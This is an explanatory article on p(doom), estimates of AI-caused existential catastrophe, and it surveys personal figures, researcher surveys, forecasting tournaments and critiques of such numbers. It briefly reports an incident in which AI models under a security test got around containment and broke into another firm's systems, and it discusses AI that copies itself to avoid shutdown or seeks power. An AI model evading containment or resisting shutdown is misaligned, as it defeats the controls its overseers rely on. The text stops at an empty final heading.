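# The p(doom) dispute: how far estimates of AI catastrophe differ and whether they mean anything

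## What p(doom) means and what people have said theirs is

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. People who worry about the dangers of AI shared these estimates among themselves for years. Since 2023, journalists have asked company heads, scientists and at least one American regulator for theirs. The answers range from about zero to above 99 percent, with computer scientists at both ends.

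P(doom) is a subjective probability, a degree of belief expressed as a number. A surgeon can base a 2 percent risk of death on the share of past patients who died, but humanity has never gone extinct, so p(doom) can't be calculated that way. AISafety.info's entry *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to predicting a match between two teams that have never met. A spectator who gives team A a 20 percent chance of winning should be willing to risk four dollars to win one on a bet that A loses.

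Nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end, so *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a thought experiment instead of a bet. A genie offers to settle the fate of the world by spinning a wheel that comes up "lose" with probability p and "win" otherwise. Almost anyone would accept if p were tiny and refuse if p were close to 1. A person's p(doom) is the value of p at which they have no preference between the spin and letting the world carry on as it is. The definition sets no deadline, and each person still has to decide what counts as losing.

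A number is useful because ordinary words can hide large differences. "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1 percent to one speaker and below 20 percent to another. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she said she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15 percent.

### From a comment thread to the evening news

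The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is by a skeptic, the programmer Tim Tyler. On 25 May 2009 Tyler wrote in a comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in reasoning and AI, "I was wondering why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated." Tyler was writing about predictions of the end of the world in general, and suspected that people made them to get attention. A year later Tyler used the term about AI, warning readers not to take their estimate of the risk from an organization that raised money to prevent the disaster. The term then seems to have been rarely used until 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion.

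The term spread after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, began to warn about AI in public. On 6 December that year, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, introduced it to general readers in an article headed "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". He described a "morbid new statistic" that had swept the industry and traced it to LessWrong. He also raised most of the doubts that critics have pressed since. People often gave a number without saying what they meant by doom, what period they had in mind, or whether they were assuming that human-level AI would arrive at all. Having a number also served a social purpose, because it marked the speaker as one of the people who had thought about the matter. Roose put his own number at 5 to 15 percent, and Casey Newton, his co-host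 on the Times podcast *Hard Fork*, put his at 5 percent.

P(doom) returned to the headlines on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that one spur was an incident that July, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI firm.

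Resignations like this had happened before, but the reply from inside the company was more unusual. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, or making an AI system's aims match what people want. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at the company did believe AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He said Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Within weeks, the economist and columnist Tim Harford called the term p(doom) "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He was unsure why this post in particular had drawn such a strong reaction, and suggested the timing or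 perhaps the cheery exclamation mark.

Unlike most estimates, Hubinger's specified both an outcome and a deadline, but it still changed as others repeated it. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gave the percentage but left out the decade. Coxon had written of people who believed AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", a much nearer date than Hubinger's. According to Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Coxon also spoke on television of a species that might not be here in five years. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's date and credited the result to Coxon. Shendruk (2026) made a similar mistake even in a critique of the number, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, which quoted "within the next decade"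 correctly but a few lines later restated it as a chance above 10 percent "by 2030".

If the risk is exactly 10 percent over ten years and each year carries the same chance, the risk by the end of 2030 is a little over 4 percent. The slip therefore more than doubles the claim. The risk by 2030 is lower still if the danger grows as the systems get stronger.

### Eleven estimates and their terms

The table below lists estimates in rough order of size, along with any terms attached to them. A dash means that the usual published lists of estimates give no terms.

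| Person | Estimate | Date | What counts as doom | Time horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs, formerly Meta | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity | — | — |
| "15", founder of the voice site 15.ai | under 1% | September 2026 | human extinction | by 2100 | allows for people stepping in |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | September 2026 | death of all humans | ten years | — |
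| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 10–20% all things considered; above 50% on own reasoning | June 2024 | — | — | — |
| Yoshua Bengio, Mila institute | 20% | July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | — | none; includes a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things going "really, really badly" | — | — |
| Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI | about 50%; about 20% | April 2023 | an irreversibly damaged future; extinction or something near it | ten years after powerful AI | powerful AI is built |
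| Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AI Safety Institute | 50% | October 2026 | — | — | superintelligence is built |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI | 70% | September 2025 | — | — | — |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | above 80% | December 2023 | — | — | — |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% to 99.999999% | 2024 | — | 100 years | — |

The best-specified estimate comes from the least famous person in the table, and many of the others look less definite when traced to their sources. LeCun tends to argue by comparison. In 2024 he thought an asteroid was more likely to wipe us out. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that by 2026 he was calling any guess a wild one and doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The second comparison allows for a far larger risk than the first.

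Some entries on the published lists are not estimates. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is listed at "above 0 percent" because he called the risk big enough to take seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10 to 90 percent. The entry comes from a 2022 essay in which he discussed one scenario, where transformative AI arrives very soon, and said only that he had little sympathy for anyone confident of an answer outside that range. Elon Musk is at 10 to 30 percent in Shendruk's table and around 20 percent in Scribner's article, which were published a week apart.

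Individual estimates can also change a lot. Hendrycks's was about 20 percent two years before he gave the figure of more than 80 percent. One forecaster, commenting on LessWrong, described changes in both directions, from 70 to 80 percent and from 80 to 60 percent. An estimate may change because someone has a new view of how soon the technology will arrive, how hard it is to control or how governments will behave, and nobody can tell which from the number alone.

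### Why nobody can line the figures up

People use "doom" to mean different outcomes. Christiano is the clearest example because he published several probabilities together: about 50 percent that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20 percent for the outcome closest to extinction. Newspapers reported the larger number, and the Independent ran a headline in which a "ChatGPT creator" gave a 50 percent chance that AI "ends in 'doom'". A reader who took "doom" to mean everyone dying would have come away with a figure two and a half times Christiano's estimate for the closest outcome.

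Some people give a low p(doom) because they define doom narrowly. One writer on LessWrong has met people who think AI might well kill 99.999 percent of humanity but keep a few thousand people alive for study, and who therefore put their p(doom) at about zero. A commenter under *How to define p(doom)* says Musk counts a permanent loss of human control as a good outcome so long as people survive in abundance. If so, Musk's number leaves out much of what Christiano's includes. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by a group that campaigns to halt AI development, uses the word more broadly, to include a social collapse after a cyberattack or an AI-made disease that kills a large part of the population. The page warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon, but it still puts all their estimates on one scale, alongside the risks of a gunshot wound to the chest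 and a year of weekly BASE jumping. *Taboo p(doom)*, another LessWrong discussion, notes that "the probability that we're doomed" can sound like the chance that disaster is already inevitable. The term usually means only the chance that disaster happens.

Time horizons vary as much. Hubinger's is ten years and Yampolskiy's is a hundred. The podcaster Lex Fridman, who says 10 percent, apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. Someone could honestly report a tiny number for 2030 and a large one for 2100 if they think today's methods will stall but some later kind of AI will be very hard to control.

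Then there is the condition. A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first, usually that somebody builds superintelligent AI. Suppose Ann says 50 percent and means "if superintelligence is built". Ben says 15 percent and means "by 2050, all told". They sound far apart. But suppose Ann also thinks there is a 30 percent chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2050, and sees no danger from AI without it. Ann's overall figure for the period is then

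0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15,

or 15 percent, and Ann and Ben may believe exactly the same thing.

People who disagree about nearly everything can also report the same number. Ben's 15 percent could come from near-certainty that superintelligence is coming and a fair amount of trust in the people building it, or from thinking superintelligence unlikely by 2050 but almost surely fatal. Bengio is one of the few to have explained some of the reasoning behind his number. He gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn against humanity at scale. Those estimates multiply to more than 25 percent, so something else must have brought his answer down to 20.

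Hinton's two figures differ for another reason. In a question-and-answer session with the research group METR in June 2024, he gave above 50 percent as his independent impression, meaning what he would believe from his own reasoning alone. His 10 to 20 percent is an all-things-considered estimate, which is lower because it gives weight to well-informed people who worry less. Neither is wrong, but mixing the two kinds distorts any average. Suppose one expert's own reasoning gives 50 percent and another's gives 10, for an average of 30. If the first expert publishes 30 after giving weight to the second's view, the average of the published figures is 20, because the second expert's opinion has been counted twice. In August 2026 Hinton repeated the 10 to 20 percent on CNN and, as Scribner reports, called all such probabilities a "wild guess".

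### Should people stop using the term?

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that people who want to reduce the risk should drop the expression, first because it is ambiguous. King lists four readings that could have wildly different probabilities: AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, AI kills us within 80 to 200 years, we die shortly after human-level AI arrives, and we die shortly after superintelligence arrives. Disputes about these readings depend on separate questions, such as whether language models can reach human-level ability, whether superintelligence would quickly follow, and whether anyone could align it. Two people who don't say which reading they mean can therefore argue at length without addressing their actual disagreement.

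King's other reasons concern persuasion, and King labels the whole post "complete speculation" drawn from arguing on Twitter. Most people find explicit probabilities odd, King argues, so attaching one to a claim that already sounds odd makes both easier to dismiss. A high p(doom) also marks the speaker as one of the group, which gives people a reason unrelated to the evidence to report a high number, and lets opponents dismiss the group as "doomers". King recommends naming the exact event when talking to people comfortable with probability, and saying something like "it's risky" to everyone else.

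A short dialogue in the comments illustrates the ambiguity better than the post does. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90 percent, meaning that humanity loses control. Bob thinks a loss of control is 95 percent likely, but he takes doom to mean everyone dying and answers 5 percent. Alice wrongly concludes that he thinks a loss of control is unlikely. Bob is in fact willing to accept it in exchange for the technology, so they seriously disagree about whether it is acceptable, which their p(doom) figures don't show. Christiano replied in the same thread that he found even "existential risk" too slippery for most purposes and preferred to talk directly about extinction or AI takeover.

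Defenders of the term mostly concede that it is vague but deny that this matters much. Responding to a later attack on the term, one LessWrong commenter argued that a 50 percent p(doom) is alarming even though it may not mean the same thing to two people, and that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no more exact. The reply was that everyone recognizes "I'm worried" as vague, whereas a percentage seems precise, so nobody thinks to ask what it means. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues more narrowly that the number helps people work out what they need to discuss. An engineer at an AI company who says under 1 percent needs to talk about whether there is a danger, while one who says 80 percent needs to talk about what to do. Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on the podcast *Doom Debates* for a figure, reports that more than a third reject either the range from 10 to 90 percent or the question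 itself. In one episode, the physicist Max Tegmark said above 90 percent and the policy writer Dean Ball said below 0.1 percent.

King's argument is strong against comparing an estimate of 20 percent with one of 50 percent, since the conversion above shows how easily a missing condition produces a gap of that size. It is weaker against a gap like the one between Tegmark and Ball. Conditions alone could turn 90 percent into 0.1 percent only for someone who put the chance of superintelligence arriving in the period at about one in 900. That person would still disagree with Tegmark, but about whether superintelligence will arrive in that period, which may not be the question they meant to debate.

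## What surveys and forecasting tournaments found

The people in the table above chose their own definitions and deadlines, and many were asked because they were famous or had strong views. A survey asks many people the same question. A forecasting tournament does too, but the participants also explain their numbers and argue with each other, sometimes for prize money.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

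AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey behind the most quoted figure, a median of 5 percent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the definition of existential catastrophe given earlier. The question had three versions, and no respondent saw more than one. They also asked almost everyone to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

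| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines that outperform people at everything | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

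The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. On the first wording, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19 percent or more. A journalist could honestly report either the median of 5 percent or the mean of 16 percent from the same answers.

The differences between the rows are odd. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is included in the second. Yet the people who got the narrower question gave a median twice as high, probably because naming a specific route to disaster made it easier to imagine. The deadline hardly changed the answers, so respondents either expected nearly all the danger to come within a century or paid little attention to the time horizon. The last question should have drawn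 the highest answers, since it assumes the technology exists, but it had the lowest mean. That may be because respondents had to leave room for four other outcomes.

In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts stresses that the four questions produced similar results, with medians of 5 or 10 percent. Everyone who finished the survey answered two of them. The similarity is good evidence against the idea that a single loaded question produced the result. But all four questions asked for percentages, and that may matter more than the wording. The journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, published in October 2025, cites an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower when they first saw example odds of rare events. A drop that large would turn 5 percent into about one in 20 million. Grace and colleagues expect AI researchers to be harder to sway,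 and they point out that respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher figures, but they didn't test the odds format on their own respondents.

The invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15 percent of the recipients took part. Of those who answered the last question in the table, 58 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. They make up between 8 and 9 percent of everyone contacted, so the survey represents the field only if the people who didn't reply hold roughly the same views as those who did. To make that more likely, the organizers sensibly offered $50 and kept the invitation vague about the subject. They also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so activists were probably not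 a large share of the sample. None of this rules out a difference in opinion between respondents and nonrespondents that is unrelated to age, country or field.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say extinction scenarios distract from the harm AI already does through discrimination and loss of privacy. Two funders with ties to the movement paid for the survey. Their involvement is a reason to examine the questions closely, but it doesn't explain why thousands of researchers, most of whom had given the subject little thought, answered as they did.

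The medians have barely changed. In 2022, the same team asked two of the same extinction questions and got medians of 5 and 10 percent. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016. A separate survey of 524 researchers in 2019 found a median of 2 percent for that outcome.

### Other samples and other questions

The choice of respondents can matter far more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll in which organizers at Harvard asked the audience of an event on the subject a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent band, about ten times the researchers' median. The organizers had changed the question slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked it more than two years after the researchers were surveyed, but their respondents had also chosen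 to attend an event about AI and extinction.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements instead of giving probabilities, and their answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool. They think future systems will have no goals of their own, we can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group sees AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself and may escape control. The groups disagree less about what to do. Although 43 percent of all respondents called catastrophic risks overstated, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

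The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. One of its basic ideas is instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Some 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract says only 21 percent had heard of it, which contradicts that figure.) Field suggests that efforts to communicate the risks should start with such concepts. The survey can't show that this would work, because people who already worry about AI may learn these concepts as a result of their worry. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, and this small, worried group could account for much of the pattern.

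Specialists who know the arguments well still disagree about whether AI self-improvement would accelerate rapidly and how dangerous it would be. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 interview study, found this division among 25 researchers who worked at leading AI companies or had published on the subject.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "our survey suggests not". This need not contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher may put the probability of extinction at 5 percent and still not count it among their concerns.

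Two more recent studies measured something other than p(doom). MIT Sloan describes a study from late 2025 in which AI researchers, policy advisers and other specialists assessed a range of AI risks in three rounds. They used a five-year horizon, so their figures can't be compared directly with estimates for 2100. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38 percent said faster progress would. Opinion may well have shifted, though the questions differ. Support for a slowdown can't be converted into a p(doom) estimate, because someone could favor one with a p(doom) of 1 percent or 50 percent.

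### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in various risks and superforecasters, who are people with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants estimated the chance of several disasters by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. These are their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by then, as Grace and colleagues report them:

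| Group | Size | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | among 59 specialists | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | among the same 59 | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The intervals show how uncertain each group's median is, and individual opinions varied much more. The AI experts' interval is wide enough to overlap the superforecasters', so eight is a very rough figure. The two sides also differed more on AI than on any other risk. They were closest on nuclear war, according to the institute's announcement of the results.

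Neither group was a random sample. Of the experts, 42 percent had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suggested that joining was a much stranger decision for an expert than for someone who forecasts as a hobby, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Part of the gap may therefore come from how fragile people think the world is in general, which has little to do with knowledge of AI.

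Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, though the institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Some participants blamed the format. They argued in written comments with teammates they knew only by username, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by the time they came. Another said no comment thread had ever changed their views.

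### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 people, nine of them superforecasters, who thought the risk from AI was very low, and 11 specialists who thought it was high. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had suggested the specialists. Over eight weeks the two groups read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

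The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said that the arguments they had heard were not what changed their estimates. The gap between the groups is far larger than in the tournament because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly. That choice makes the reasons for the disagreement easier to see, but it also means that the gap doesn't measure how much experts and superforecasters differ in general.

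Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Different expectations about the next few years were not the main reason either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change both sides' estimates. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer to even one of the strongest questions would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

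Both sides expected very capable AI. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as a population collapse or widespread misery, at 30 percent, not far below the worried group's 40 percent.

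The institute traces much of this to different starting points. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. One commenter on the results thought the difference was unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade a group chosen for good judgment should worry the people making them. The second commenter has a point, but it is strongest if the skeptics' good judgment about elections and economies extends to AI risk.

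### New forecasts in 2026

The institute's newest figures come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The experts estimated its probability under a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

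| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the forecast risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some doubted that a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because smaller disasters would lead governments to step in first.

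The 10 percent is not a p(doom), because it includes disasters that kill a tenth of humanity and leave more than seven billion people alive. Extinction must be less likely than that. The question also leaves out a permanent loss of human control that could happen with few deaths.

Superforecasters gave low probabilities for the end of humanity in the earlier studies, but they consider serious harm short of that likely. Their median probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70 percent, above the experts' 62 percent and twice the public's 35 percent.

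### Whose numbers deserve trust?

Nobody can check the tournament's forecasts for 2100 yet, but some of its short-range questions now have answers. In July 2025, AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. In 2022, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-range questions, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters gave neither higher nor lower estimates of extinction risk than the less accurate ones.

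It is still tempting to conclude that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction too. They underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, and their reputation rests on questions about other things. But a mistake about speed changes an extinction estimate only as far as the estimate depended on speed. The skeptics of 2023 already gave very capable AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100. If they saw no danger without it, their figure for catastrophe once it arrives was

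0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%.

Making its arrival certain would therefore raise their estimate from 0.12 to 0.13 percent, while the worried group was at 20.

The skeptics expected centuries to pass before AI took over from humans as the main force in the world. If they are as wrong about that as they were about mathematics, their risk estimate should rise by much more. As a rough illustration, multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38 percent from the tournament by five, the multiplier from the 2026 panel, gives 1.9 percent. That is still below the AI experts' 3 percent, and the experts underestimated progress too. The multiplier comes from a different group and a different event.

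In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey that date moved up to 2047, but the median estimates of extinction risk did not change. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions, so the answers could do little to show which side was right.

The missed forecasts count against the skeptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The two groups in the 2023 project also disagreed about whether advanced AI would develop goals that lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would be difficult for it, and how well society would respond. The missed forecasts are much weaker evidence on those questions.

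## Can anyone justify or test such a number?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one can justify an estimate of extinction risk well enough for governments to act on it. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't mind researchers or companies forecasting extinction. But they say a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and a probability alone doesn't provide one. If two people announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence first.

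A forecaster could try to justify an estimate to a skeptic by counting similar past cases, by modeling how the danger arises, or by relying on judgment backed by a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI extinction.

### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. The insurer has to choose the class, such as drivers in the same city or drivers of the same age. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by about 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these is much of a guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

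No asteroid impact has wiped out humanity either, but scientists have evidence for estimating the risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer impacts get as size increases, then extend that pattern to sizes nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable record of smaller events. The models that got out of OpenAI's security test in July 2026 might count as a small first entry, but nobody knows how much rarer a larger loss of control should be.

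Choosing a reference class is difficult for any event, not only an AI catastrophe. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who pointed out in 1949 that any event belongs to many classes, which give different probabilities. Drivers, like AI, have no single correct class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and say the two cases differ in degree, but the difference is very large. Changing the class changes a driver's estimated risk by about a fifth, whereas in the 2023 forecasting project, the skeptics and the worried participants relied on different precedents and gave estimates more than a hundred times apart.

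Past cases still provide some evidence. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) notes that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, which is a reason to start with a low estimate. He adds that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, which is a reason to raise the estimate, though past cases don't show by how much.

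### Models

A reliable model can make up for a lack of past cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think there is none for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people will govern it. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made one of the most careful attempts to supply some structure in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. In 2023, Open Philanthropy paid for a group of superforecasters to estimate the same probabilities.

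| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Building a version that won't seek power is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
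| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith reported about 5 percent, and by May 2022 had raised it to more than 10.

Every input is a judgment, so the multiplication can't supply the basis that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. Carlsmith didn't claim that it could. He used numbers because he thought they would convey his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and would help people disagree with him productively. They did. The superforecasters gave the first three steps higher probabilities than he did and the last three much lower ones, and ended up at 1 percent overall. They were readier than Carlsmith to believe that dangerous AI was coming, but far more confident that people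 would contain it. (Their column multiplies to only 0.2 percent, because a group's typical answers to each step needn't multiply to its typical answer overall.)

Carlsmith also warned about multiplying the probabilities of many premises. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so rate the later ones too low. They also hesitate to give probabilities near 100 percent, so each extra step lowers the product even if it adds no real obstacle. And a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps, which makes the product a lower bound.

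Some reviewers of his report had a more basic objection, that survival is what requires many things to go right. The choice matters a great deal. Someone who feels 80 percent sure of each of six steps gets

0.80⁶ ≈ 0.26.

The risk is 26 percent if those are six steps to catastrophe, but 74 percent if they are six things that all have to go right. Carlsmith tried shorter and reversed versions of his argument and got about 5 percent each time, though he admitted he was used to his own numbers by then. When he put low and high guesses into the six steps, he got results from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

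In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates gets about 1.6 percent by handling the uncertainty differently. Bates argues that averages mislead when someone's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. Even if that is true, a person's p(doom) can reasonably be higher than 3 percent. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent faces an overall risk of about 5 percent, and they need that figure for a decision they can make only once.

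*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). The effect can be larger than that of any new evidence. One blogger's all-things-considered estimate rose from 3.38 to 17.42 percent in about a year, while the independent impression behind it went only from 37.5 to 42.22 percent. The first method had cut the figure more than tenfold, partly because so many predictions of the end of the world have failed. The blogger then decided that most of those came from cranks, and that a better reference class was warnings by leading experts about their own field. It has one other member, nuclear weapons. The new method gives 60 percent of the weight to superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88 percent:

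0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%.

The same formula gives 15.5 percent when applied to the previous year's 37.5 percent, so about 12 of the 14 percentage points came from the change of method. The blogger calls the 60 percent weight largely arbitrary.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think there is an earlier problem, which is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Regulators know what liver damage looks like before anyone tests a new drug, so they only have to estimate how likely it is, but nobody may have imagined many of the harms from AI. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each, with both groups repeating the exercise as they learn. As a precedent, they cite a US government exercise in which insurers estimate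 their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta. But that exercise assumes the explosion happens, whereas the hard part for AI is estimating the likelihood.

A model of AI risk can be useful without producing an overall probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a formal analysis, suggests asking which assumptions matter most and what evidence would change the assessment, even when nobody can estimate that probability precisely.

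### Personal judgment

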